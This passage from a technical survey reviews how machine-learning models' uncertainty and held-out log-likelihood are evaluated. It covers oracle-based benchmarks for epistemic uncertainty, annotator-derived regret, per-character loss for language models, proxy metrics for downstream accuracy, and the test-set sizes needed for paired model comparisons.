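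One loss they analyse scores every probability in Q against the label and averages the scores. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. A learner that is certain of 0.7 has an average log-loss of 0.611 nats, while one that splits its belief equally between 0.6 and 0.8 has an average of 0.636. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over Q is never lower than the loss of Q's average prediction, so the loss is lowest when Q puts all its weight on a single value. That value is 0.7 after seven heads in ten tosses and also after 700 heads in 1,000, so Q is equally narrow in both cases.

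Ordinary held-out log-likelihood instead scores the average prediction, which removes the penalty for a wide Q. It still does not reward a Q that accurately represents the learner's uncertainty, because both learners give heads a probability of 0.7 and differ only in their joint predictions.

Another family of losses adds a penalty for certainty, equal to λ times the KL divergence from Q to a uniform distribution. If every toss carries this penalty and the loss is the log-loss, the best Q has a density at θ proportional to

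θ^(h/λ) × (1 − θ)^((1 − h)/λ)

where h is the share of heads. The number of tosses does not appear in the formula. The table compares the standard deviation of Q with that of the exact Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior.

| | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 700 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.131 | 0.014 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.248 | 0.248 |

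With λ = 0.1, Q matches the exact posterior after ten tosses but is nine times too wide after 1,000. Reducing λ as data accumulate would fix this, but the choice of λ would then determine how uncertain the model appears.

Bengs and colleagues require that, under a suitable loss, the expected uncertainty falls as observations accumulate and Q eventually concentrates on the true probability. They prove that averaged convex losses fail these requirements, and that penalised losses fail them when λ is too large or too small.

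The simulations are less clear-cut than the theory. With λ = 1, uncertainty fell steadily between ten tosses and 100,000. The reported values match those expected from a single penalty for the whole sample, which is closer to ordinary Bayesian updating than a penalty on every toss. Even so, Q was about equally wide after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. The exact posterior for the second coin would be less than half as wide. The simulated learner minimised the Brier score, which does not account for the smaller variance of a biased coin.

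The proofs cover only the losses that researchers had proposed by then, and Bengs and colleagues leave open whether a better one exists. They also argue that epistemic uncertainty has no objective true value, because it depends on what the learner assumed before seeing data. Researchers can avoid this difficulty in a benchmark by generating the problems from a prior they choose, which determines how uncertain an ideal learner should be.

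### A truth built from a known prior

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took this approach for regression. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and replaced the outcomes with ones generated by functions drawn from a known prior. Conditioning the prior on the training data gives a reference posterior over the functions that remain plausible. The true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction is then its expected excess loss over these functions. For squared error, it has two parts:

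epistemic uncertainty = variance of the function's value + (prediction − mean of the function's value)²

Suppose the plausible values at some input have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, and the model predicts 6. Its epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the squared bias, 4 + (6 − 5)² = 5. The variance alone would leave out the bias. If the function that generated the data happened to equal 6 at that input, the squared distance from the prediction to that function would be zero, even though the training data could not have shown that the prediction was right.

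The researchers used three oracles: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian version of an ensemble of decision trees, and a small Bayesian neural network. Combining these with four noise patterns and two ways of covering the input space gave 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. For each of 17 methods, they computed the rank correlation between its epistemic scores and the true values across inputs. This measures how well a method ranks inputs by epistemic uncertainty, but not whether its scores are the right size, so doubling every score would not change the correlation.

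The average correlations with the truth ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. They were highest for a variational Gaussian process, which models the function and its noise level separately, and a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. The latter places a Gaussian process on a network's features and constrains the network so that distant inputs do not get nearly identical features. Deep kernel learning, a similar method without that constraint, had a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for the spectral-normalised method. The constraint also improved four other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, but not ensembles or dropout.

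Evidential regression was one of the two worst methods and illustrates the objection to learning epistemic uncertainty from outcomes. Its network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over the mean and variance of the outcome. Wizgall and colleagues explain, drawing on earlier work, that many settings of these numbers give exactly the same prediction for the outcome. A total variance of 4 could be 3 aleatoric and 1 epistemic, or the reverse, and both splits would get the same held-out log-likelihood on any test set.

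Most methods' scores tracked the reference posterior's variance better than they tracked the full epistemic uncertainty. The scores partly reflected where data were scarce but largely left out the methods' own bias.

The ranking of methods was fairly stable across the three oracles, with a Kendall's W of 0.81. W is 1 when all rankings agree and about 0.33 when three rankings are unrelated, and 0.81 means an average rank correlation of about 0.7 between pairs of oracles. Changing the noise pattern or the coverage of the inputs affected the ranking less (W of 0.94 and 0.98, respectively). The two methods above and an ordinary Gaussian process led under every oracle, and the same two methods always came last.

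The oracles' rankings differ partly because methods do better when their prior resembles the oracle's. The table shows each family's average rank out of 17, where lower is better.

| Family | Matching oracle | Other oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian processes | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Neural networks | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Tree ensembles | 9.0 | 12.8 |

The gain is a little under one rank for Gaussian processes and neural networks but almost four for tree ensembles. A benchmark with only a Gaussian process oracle would therefore have identified the best methods correctly but underrated tree ensembles. The synthetic test of XLL may have the same bias, because it also relied on a single Gaussian process. Using three oracles does not remove every shared bias. The Bayesian network was kept small to limit computation, and Wizgall and colleagues note that this may favour smoother functions than a larger one would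 produce.

They also checked a common substitute for a known truth, out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether a model is more uncertain about inputs from a different source. They trained the methods on white wines and tested whether the epistemic scores were higher for red wines. The ranking largely agreed with the benchmark's, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But most red wines lie so far from the white ones that a simple distance measure separates them almost perfectly. Among red and white wines equally far from the training data, the correlation fell to between 0 and 0.3, and ensembles ranked first. The two best methods in the benchmark gave these red wines barely higher scores than the white ones, although the Gaussian process oracle was more uncertain about the red wines. A good average rank therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will be more uncertain about every kind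 of unfamiliar input.

### Many annotators as an approximate oracle

Researchers can estimate the true label probabilities for a photograph by asking many people to label it. CIFAR-10H contains about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If forty people label an image "cat" and ten label it "dog", the estimated probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, used this dataset, eight smaller image collections in fields such as microscopy, and a set of faces with several age guesses each. They judge an epistemic score by how well it predicts a model's regret, which is its expected loss minus the loss of the best possible forecast. For log-loss, the KL identity gives the regret at each image:

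regret = KL(p‖q)

Here p is the annotators' distribution and q is the model's prediction. If p gives "cat" 0.9 and q gives it 0.55, the regret under log loss is 0.29 nats. If only the predicted class counts, the regret is zero, because "cat" is still the right choice. On CIFAR-10H, rankings of the methods by regret under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

With only fifty annotators, sampling error raises the measured regret by about 0.01 nats on average for an image that divides people between two classes. This is small compared with one network's average regret of 0.34 nats. A larger concern is that annotators may interpret an image differently from the process that produced the training labels. The regret would then include this difference, even for a network that had learned the training labels perfectly.

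A model that may abstain needs a rule for choosing which images to reject. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if the user limits both the expected loss and the regret on accepted images, the rule that accepts the most images has the form

accept if (1 − w) × aleatoric uncertainty + w × regret ≤ threshold

with w between ½ and 1. At w = ½, the rule orders images by total expected loss, as in ordinary selective prediction. At w = 1, it considers only regret. They illustrate the difference with two images:

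| | Ambiguous image | Clear image |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of "cat" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model's probability of "cat" | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty (nats) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Regret (nats) | 0 | 0.60 |

Ordering images by total loss rejects the ambiguous image first, while ordering them by regret rejects the clear one first. The order switches at w ≈ 0.54. If rejected images go to a better-informed person, it is better to send the clear image, because nobody can improve on the model's prediction for the ambiguous one.

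Two other popular tests of epistemic uncertainty have different optimal rules. The best rule for out-of-distribution detection compares how common an input is in the two sources, whatever its label, and a rare image can still be easy to classify. The best rule for active learning estimates how much a new label would improve the retrained model across all inputs. A single strange image can have high regret even if labeling it would barely improve the model on other inputs.

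The researchers ranked the methods by each task, and the rankings showed these differences. The table gives the rank correlation between the regret ranking and the ranking for each of the other tasks. For the smaller image collections, it gives the median over the five with stable regret rankings.

| Data | Out-of-distribution detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
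| CIFAR-10H | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Smaller image collections | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Faces | 0.47 to 0.64 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

With only 14 methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.65. The active learning result is more convincing because it is close to zero on all three kinds of data. On CIFAR-10H, repeating the regret task with different random seeds gave rankings with a correlation of 0.93, so noise in the regret ranking can't explain the disagreement there.

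Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret as the selection score in active learning. On the smaller image collections, this worked about as well as choosing images at random, or worse. On the faces it beat random choice, but ordinary scores such as prediction entropy generally did better on both kinds of data. A method with perfect epistemic scores could therefore rank below others in an active learning comparison. Results in such comparisons depend mainly on how accurate the predictions are. Among 31 CIFAR-10 runs that differed only in how they chose images, the accuracy of the retrained models had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how low their average regret was, but only 0.17 with how well their epistemic scores ordered the regret.

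Selective prediction needs only ordinary test labels, and it agreed well with the regret task, but it becomes less informative about epistemic uncertainty as the models approach the true distribution. When most of the expected loss is regret, ordering images by expected loss or by regret gives nearly the same result. As a model improves, more of its remaining loss is aleatoric, and the two orderings diverge. On one collection of tree photographs, training on the annotators' full distributions reduced regret to 23% of the expected loss, and the correlation between the two tasks' rankings of methods fell to 0.25.

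A method can also order its regret well while predicting badly. Evidential classification, a relative of the evidential regression above, ranked first on CIFAR-10H for log-loss regret under a score that adjusts for the total amount of regret. Without the adjustment, it came last of the 14 methods and deep ensembles came third. Evidential classification's epistemic and aleatoric scores also put the images in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.999, so it ranked first without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The true epistemic and aleatoric values had a correlation of 0.87, so CIFAR-10H is a weak test of whether a method can tell them apart.

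### Exact probabilities for generated images

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, replace the annotators with a generative model. They train a separate normalising flow for each class. A flow is a network that converts random noise into images through reversible steps, so it can also compute the exact density of any image. Bayes' theorem turns the densities into label probabilities:

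p(cat | image) = p(image | cat) × p(cat) / (sum of the same product over all classes)

These probabilities are exact for images generated by the flows, so the researchers could measure the entropy and the KL divergence in a classifier's log-loss separately. They call the divergence epistemic error, and it measures how wrong the model is, regardless of the model's own uncertainty estimate.

The entropy was 0.012 nats for generated pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. The table shows the KL divergence of two classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer trained from scratch, and their total loss, which is the KL divergence plus the entropy.

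| Training images | ResNet, KL | ResNet, total | Transformer, KL | Transformer, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.172 | 0.131 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.129 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.117 | 0.129 |

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that entropy dominates the total loss and so hides continued learning, and that both architectures end with a similar total loss. Their figures for these two classifiers support neither conclusion. The entropy is smaller than every KL divergence in the table, and the transformer's final total loss is more than three times the ResNet's. Ordinary test loss would have shown the ResNet improving and the transformer stalling.

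The oracle makes it possible to measure how much of a model's loss is avoidable. This is about two-thirds of the ResNet's final loss and about nine-tenths of the transformer's. Avoidable error could be less visible in the test loss on the harder ImageNet task, where the entropy was about 0.10 nats. If a model's KL divergence there fell from 0.02 to 0.01, its avoidable error would halve, but its total loss would fall by only 8%.

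The KL divergence also fell as a power of the number of training images. For a larger ResNet on the animal pictures, the reported exponent was 0.039, so a hundred times more data reduces the divergence by only 16%. The divergence fell much faster for the smaller ResNet in the table, with an exponent of about 0.3 between its first and last rows. Such a large difference between related networks suggests that the exponent depends heavily on the details of training.

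The oracle can also be used to measure the size of a distribution shift as a KL divergence. Changing the class proportions barely affected accuracy at KL divergences where adding noise to the images made it fall sharply, so the size of a shift predicts the loss of accuracy poorly.

How far these results apply to real photographs depends on how accurately the flows model them. An image has thousands of pixel values, and small errors in modelling each one can add up to a large error in the log density. With two equally common classes, a difference of 10 nats between their log densities gives one of them a probability of 0.99995. The flows may therefore make labels look more certain than they are for real images and so underestimate the entropy.

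### Two metrics that need only test labels

Annotators and generative models are unavailable for most datasets. In *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025) instead ask what truth can be learned from an ordinary test set. For two-class problems, they prove which ordering of the inputs gives the best value of each of two metrics for uncertainty scores.

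UQ-AUC, which researchers already used widely, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is highest exactly when the score orders inputs by the true probability that the model's prediction is wrong. One label per input is enough because labels drawn from the true distribution produce more errors where this probability is higher.

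Pignet and colleagues introduce UQ-C-index, which replaces the division into right and wrong predictions with a gap, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the observed label. The index measures how often, in a pair of inputs, the one with the larger gap also has the higher uncertainty score. It is highest when the scores rank inputs by 1 minus the model's probability for the class that is truly most likely. This ranking ignores lucky successes, where the model picks the less likely class and the observed label happens to match.

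To test the metrics, the researchers computed both true orderings. They did this exactly for synthetic data, and used repeated human labels for two image datasets and one text dataset. They then measured how closely each uncertainty score followed each true ordering, and correlated this closeness with the metric across many models.

| Data | UQ-AUC, own truth | UQ-AUC, other truth | UQ-C-index, own truth | UQ-C-index, other truth |
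|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.96 | about 0 |
| ImageNet, relabelled | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Text messages | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

Each metric follows its own truth well, except for UQ-AUC on CIFAR-10H. This may be because most CIFAR-10 images are easy, so many pairs of images have almost identical chances of error. The measure of closeness counts every pair, including these, while UQ-AUC compares only correct predictions with wrong ones. On both image datasets, each metric correlates poorly with the other's truth, so the two can't replace each other.

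These guarantees do not conflict with the objection to eliciting epistemic uncertainty from outcomes, because neither metric's true ordering is purely epistemic. For the ambiguous image above, the model's prediction matches the true probabilities exactly, yet the image's value is 0.5 in both orderings. For the clear image, where all the uncertainty is epistemic, the chance of a wrong prediction is 0 and the UQ-C-index value is 0.45. A score therefore does better on both metrics if it ranks the ambiguous image as more uncertain, whereas regret ranks the clear image first. A user who wants to know which predictions are likely to be wrong can rely on UQ-AUC with ordinary test labels, but it can't show whether more data would help.

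## Language models ranked by held-out loss

A language model is also a classifier. It processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its held-out loss is the average log-loss over texts that were not in its training data:

loss per token = −(1/N) × [log q(t₁) + log q(t₂ | t₁) + … + log q(t_N | all earlier tokens)]

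The terms in the bracket add up to the log probability of the whole text, so the loss is the joint log-loss divided by the number of tokens. Researchers often report the exponential of this loss, called perplexity.

### Tokens, characters and the missing entropy

Dividing by the number of tokens, N, can misrank models that have different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose models A and B each have a total log-loss of 768 nats on the same text. A's tokeniser cuts the text into 300 tokens and B's into 240, so A's loss per token is 2.56 nats and B's is 3.20, although they predict the text equally well. Model C predicts it worse, with a total loss of 800 nats, but its tokeniser cuts the text into 400 tokens, so it has the lowest loss per token, 2.00 nats.

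Dividing total loss by characters or bytes instead of tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable, because every model then has the same denominator. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) compared four models this way, using each model's average number of characters per token. Three of the four had almost identical losses with more than 1,000 characters of preceding text, but the models differed clearly with fewer than 100. A ranking on short snippets may therefore not hold for long documents.

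The conversion also allows a comparison with people. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories. That is 3.69 bits per token, or 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character if a token averages three to four characters. Claude Shannon estimated about 1 bit per character from a game in which people guessed the next letter.

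Both figures are model losses, so they are only upper bounds on the entropy of English, and nobody knows how far below them the entropy lies. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text the loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, the longest they tested, with no sign of levelling off. Their results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as the context grows.

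As with image classifiers, the unknown entropy does not affect the ranking, but without knowing it we cannot tell how much of the avoidable loss an improvement removes. A fall from 0.60 to 0.58 nats per character removes a third of the avoidable loss if the entropy is 0.54, but only about 3% if the entropy is close to zero.

For three of the four models, the average entropy of the predictions closely matched the loss at long contexts. Scheibner and colleagues point out that this would happen if the models were very close to the true distribution, but could also happen otherwise. Temperature scaling produces the same match in a poor image classifier. The match therefore shows little more than that the model's overall confidence is right, which isn't enough to justify using the model's uncertainty to estimate the entropy of the true distribution.

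Zhong and colleagues estimate the entropy of text from its structure. They divide each text into at most four coherent chunks, then divide each chunk the same way until they reach single tokens or small groups of tokens. If every possible division were equally likely, the resulting trees would have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured loss. But real texts may divide in more regular ways, which would lower the entropy, so this figure can't be used as a lower bound on the loss.

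### Prompts with a known best prediction

Researchers can supply the missing entropy by writing prompts whose best continuation they can calculate. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of random symbols and examined their predictions for the next one. In the simplest task the symbols are 0 and 1, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Under a standard prior, the exact posterior predictive after n symbols, of which h are 1s, gives the next 1 a probability of

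(h + ½) / (n + 1)

After 180 1s in 256 binary symbols, the exact probability that the next symbol is 1 is (180 + ½)/(256 + 1), or about 0.702. With four possible symbols, the probability of each is its count plus ½, divided by n + 2, where n is the number of symbols observed so far. Researchers know both the exact prediction and the model's, so they can compute the KL divergence from the first to the second without drawing a next symbol.

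The evaluation used only the probabilities of the permitted symbols, which together received more than 99.9% of the model's probability. It also mixed the model's prediction with a uniform distribution given 1% weight, which prevents a near-zero probability from dominating the average. With 256 symbols in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model had a KL divergence of 0.020 bits on the two-symbol task and 0.039 bits on the four-symbol task.

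A forecaster who predicts 0.62 when the right probability is 0.70 also loses 0.020 bits. This is a small part of the loss on a typical coin, but it is large for someone who has seen 256 tosses, because an ideal learner with that many tosses scores only about 0.003 bits worse than someone who knows the bias. If the biases vary as the prior assumes, the model predicts about as well after 256 tosses as an ideal learner would after roughly 30.

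Much of the shortfall seems to come from the model's sensitivity to the order of the symbols. The exact prediction depends only on the counts, but the model's prediction changes when the same symbols are reordered. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence over orderings equals the KL divergence of the averaged prediction plus a term that is never negative. When they averaged the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions over shuffled prompts, its divergence on the two-symbol task was 0.002 bits. The comparison with 0.020 is rough because they measured the two divergences in opposite directions.

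Another test uses regression. The prompt lists pairs of digits in which the second is a noisy linear function of the first, and the model has to predict the second digit of the last pair. A harder version has two inputs. The table gives the KL divergence from the exact prediction, in bits.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 256 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
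| Four symbols | 256 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Regression, one input | 100 | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Regression, two inputs | 100 | 0.318 | 0.325 |

The larger model is clearly closer to the oracle on the symbol tasks but slightly further from it on regression. So even scoring against the exact answer ranks the models only on the task tested, and these tasks are very different from predicting ordinary prose.

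A small divergence also does not show that a model reasons as a Bayesian would. After 256 symbols, predicting the observed frequencies gives almost the same probabilities as the exact Bayesian formula, and Chlon and colleagues say that these results alone can't distinguish the two methods. The methods differ more clearly on short prompts. With four examples of the four-symbol task, the observed frequencies nearly always gave some possible symbol a probability of zero, while the model kept some probability for symbols it had not yet seen. Its averaged predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies.

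### When the goal is task accuracy

Most users care more about whether a model solves their problems than about how well it predicts text. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether ranking models by loss shows which ones solve problems best. They measured the accuracy of 18 reasoning models, from six families and with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation between accuracy on these benchmarks and loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, was 0.36.

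Their alternative uses written solutions to the benchmark problems from three strong open-weight models. The candidate model processes each solution without having to solve the problem itself, and the researchers record its probabilities for the next token at every position. The idea is that a model may fail to find a crucial step by itself but still give it a high probability when given the earlier steps.

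They compute ten quantities at each token from these probabilities, including the log-loss, the entropy of the prediction, the rank of the solution's token in the prediction, and whether that token is among the top one, two, three or five. They average each quantity over the last 1,000 tokens of a solution under eight weightings, which gives 80 proxy metrics. Some weightings emphasise rare tokens, and others emphasise tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain or differs from the solution.

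The weighting can change a score considerably. Suppose a model gives one token in a solution a probability of 0.95 and a harder one 0.30. The plain average log-loss is 0.63 nats. Weighting each token by one minus its probability raises the average to 1.13 nats, almost all of it from the harder token.

Patel and colleagues need the accuracy of some models on some benchmarks to combine the metrics. They repeatedly chose a combination using four benchmarks and 60% of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks with all the models. The table shows the resulting rank correlations with accuracy, signed so that higher is better. MMLU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, covers broad professional knowledge.

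| Score | Average of six benchmarks | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| rBridge, a weighted loss on solutions | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Three proxy metrics | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Linear combination of all 80 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Three proxy metrics, oracle selection | 0.88 | 0.88 |

"Oracle selection" here means that the researchers chose the three metrics using the accuracy of every model on all six benchmarks, including the results they were trying to predict. It does not involve a true predictive distribution. There are 82,160 ways to choose three metrics from 80, each with many possible weights, and with only 18 models some combinations will fit well by luck. The 0.78 is therefore a better guide than the 0.88 to what a user could expect.

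The learned proxies also reflect information that the losses don't, since the researchers chose the proxies using accuracy on related benchmarks. Both baselines are losses, so the comparison doesn't show whether the proxies would beat a ranking by average accuracy on the other four benchmarks.

Unweighted loss predicted accuracy poorly even on more relevant text. On MMLU-Pro, the loss on the written solutions had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy, about half that of the loss on web pages.

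Held-out loss is more likely to reflect how well models solve problems when they belong to one family, because they usually share a tokeniser and similar training and differ mainly in size. Larger models in a family tend to predict text better and solve more problems. Xia and colleagues (2023), cited by Patel and colleagues, found that within the OPT family, perplexity predicted performance on 74 tasks better than model size or training compute did.

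Model families differ in their tokenisers and their later training. Patel and colleagues say they computed their web loss over ten million tokens and mention no conversion to characters or bytes, so different tokenisers may explain part of the weak correlation. Training a model to reason through problems can raise its accuracy without improving its predictions of web pages, and may make them worse. Two models with the same loss can therefore have had very different amounts of training for the tasks that matter.

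Loss can still track benchmark performance across model families. Huang and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and benchmark scores across 31 models. This is a good reason to convert loss to bits per character before concluding that loss is uninformative. It does not show that the conversion would have fixed the ranking of the 18 reasoning models, because the models and tasks were different.

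The relationship between loss and accuracy can change even within a single training run. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to early versions of OLMo-3-7B and used them to predict the accuracy of the final model, which had about 18 times as much training, on ten easier benchmarks. The average error was 5.9 percentage points for curves based on web loss and 2.4 for curves based on a proxy metric, but the loss curves were the most accurate on three of the ten benchmarks.

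### Scoring predictions about language models

Accuracy stops distinguishing models once they all solve nearly every problem in a benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the written record of how a model solved easy problems can predict its success on harder ones. It ranks prediction methods by the log-likelihood they assign to held-out measurements of a model's capability.

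The study groups models by the half-year of their release. The methods have to predict the capabilities of eight models from one half-year, using the seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. A problem counts as easy if the three strongest reference models all solve it. The study measures capability on the other problems, using a statistical model that jointly estimates each problem's difficulty and each model's ability. The methods receive only correct solutions to easy problems, so they can't use the number of mistakes to predict capability.

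The most successful method, pairwise judging, has a language model judge which of two correct solutions came from the more capable model. Other methods score each solution separately or use measurable features of the text, such as its length. The baseline always predicts the average capability of the reference models.

Each method predicts a single number for a model's capability, so the researchers build a predictive distribution around it. They leave out one reference model at a time, predict its capability from the others, and take the root-mean-square error, s. The predictive distribution for a new model is a Student t distribution centred on the method's prediction with scale s. Its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's to allow for the small number of errors used to calculate s. The score is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which is the method's log density at the measured capability minus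 the baseline's. A positive LLR favours the method. The information gain in virtual staining also subtracts a reference's log density from the method's.

The ratio adds a penalty for false confidence. Suppose two methods each miss a capability by 1 unit, so their squared errors are equal. With eight reference models, a method whose predictive distribution has a scale of 1 gets a log density of −1.49, while one with a scale of 0.4 gets −2.59 because its narrower distribution has less density at the true value. If both predictions had been exactly right, the narrower distribution would have scored higher.

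The results for 16 new models, averaged over science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, show that this can change the conclusion:

| Method | Mean squared error | Average LLR (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 0 |
| Text features | 0.86 | −0.26 (0.30) |
| Text embeddings | 1.01 | 0.04 (0.06) |
| Scoring each solution alone | 1.01 | −0.21 (0.16) |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.68 (0.21) |

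Every method had a lower squared error than the baseline, and the improvement was statistically significant for all but text features. Only pairwise judging had a significantly positive average log-likelihood ratio (LLR), and it gave the measured capabilities about twice the density that the baseline did, as a geometric mean. Two methods had negative average LLRs despite their lower squared errors, so their distributions were too narrow for the errors they made on new models.

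The baseline is easy to beat because new models tend to be better than old ones. In coding, all eight models from early 2026 had higher estimated capability than the average of the late-2025 reference models. A baseline that added the usual half-year of progress would probably have scored much better, which would have made the ratios smaller.

Seven or eight reference models also provide little information about the right scale. Even if the errors were independent and Gaussian, eight of them would be compatible with a true spread between about 0.7 and 1.9 times the estimate. The choice of models also matters. Removing the strongest reference models made pairwise judging much less accurate, while removing the weakest reduced accuracy less.

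The t distribution allows for a small sample, but it still assumes that errors on new models resemble errors on the reference models. This assumption failed in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. In mathematics, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.24 for the three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models' capabilities by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The reference models included no reasoning models, so leave-one-out tests on the reference models could not have revealed how large these errors would be.

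## How many test points a ranking needs

The KL identity applies to a model's expected log-likelihood, which averages over every outcome the true distribution could produce. A test set contains only a sample of those outcomes, so its average log-likelihood has sampling error. If that error is larger than the gap between two models' expected log-likelihoods, the worse model can easily score higher on the test set.

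### Paired differences

For each test outcome, subtract the log-likelihood that one model gives it from the log-likelihood that the other gives it. The gap between the models' scores is the average of these N differences. If the outcomes are independent, its standard error is

SE = s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose that the true gap is 0.01 nats and s is 0.3. The gap equals two standard errors when N = (2 × 0.3 / 0.01)² = 3,600. Even then, the observed gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. Exceeding that threshold in 80% of test sets takes about 7,300 points.

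Deshpande and colleagues use a stricter rule. They calculate a 95% interval for each model's score and call one model better only if the two intervals don't overlap. This was good enough for their large synthetic test sets, but it ignores the fact that both models predict the same outcomes. A blurred photograph tends to lower both scores, and subtraction removes the shared part. If the two models' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, then

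s² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

In the example, s would be 0.3 if both standard deviations were 1 and the correlation were 0.955. For these values, the table shows how many test points per model each method needs for a gap of 0.01 nats to reach that method's threshold.

| Comparison | Test points |
|---|---|
| Paired differences, two standard errors | 3,600 |
| A separate test set for each model, two standard errors | 80,000 |
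| Two 95% intervals that must not overlap | 160,000 |

The unpaired formula can also understate the error in a comparison, which pairing corrects. If one forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, every toss that raises one score lowers the other, so the scores have a correlation of −1.

If two models' scores have the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference, s², is 2σ²(1 − ρ). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that users often omit the factor of 2 by applying the correction 1 − ρ to a sample size meant for a single model. Three of the five tools it examined make this mistake easy. Here, the mistake would give 1,800 test points instead of 3,600.

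Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing helps when comparing language models by accuracy. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, and a paired one about 8. Averaging each model's results over repeated attempts at each problem lowers this to 2 to 4 points, because it removes the randomness in the model's answers. Log-likelihood has a similar source of noise when a method such as dropout estimates probabilities from random draws, and using more draws reduces that noise.

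The standard error formula assumes independent outcomes, but outcomes for questions about the same passage or tokens from the same text often aren't independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction that adds the covariance between items in the same cluster. If each text supplies ten items and their differences have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as under independence, so the example needs about 10,000 points.

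Comparing many models also increases the number of test points needed. Seven models form 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good, about one pair on average would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every pair, including those the user doesn't report. Under Holm's procedure, one of its corrections, the most significant of the 21 differences has to exceed about three standard errors, which raises the requirement from 3,600 test points to about 8,300.

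### Events missing from the test set

The standard deviation s is an estimate from the test set, so it can't reflect outcomes that the test set lacks. If an event occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test set of 1,000 contains no such event with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Model A gives this event the right probability, 10⁻⁴, and model B gives it 10⁻¹⁰⁰. On all other outcomes, B scores 0.01 nats higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The event lowers B's expected score relative to A's by 0.0001 × log(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹⁰⁰) = 0.022 nats, so A is better overall by 0.012 nats. But the event is absent from nine test sets out of ten, and in those B has the higher expected score.

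A researcher with one of those test sets would estimate s as 0.3 and conclude that 3,600 points are enough. The true standard deviation is 2.2, and the gap reaches two standard errors only at about 136,000 points. In a test set of 1,000, the event has no effect on B's average if it doesn't occur, but a single occurrence lowers the average by 0.22 nats, ten times the expected reduction.

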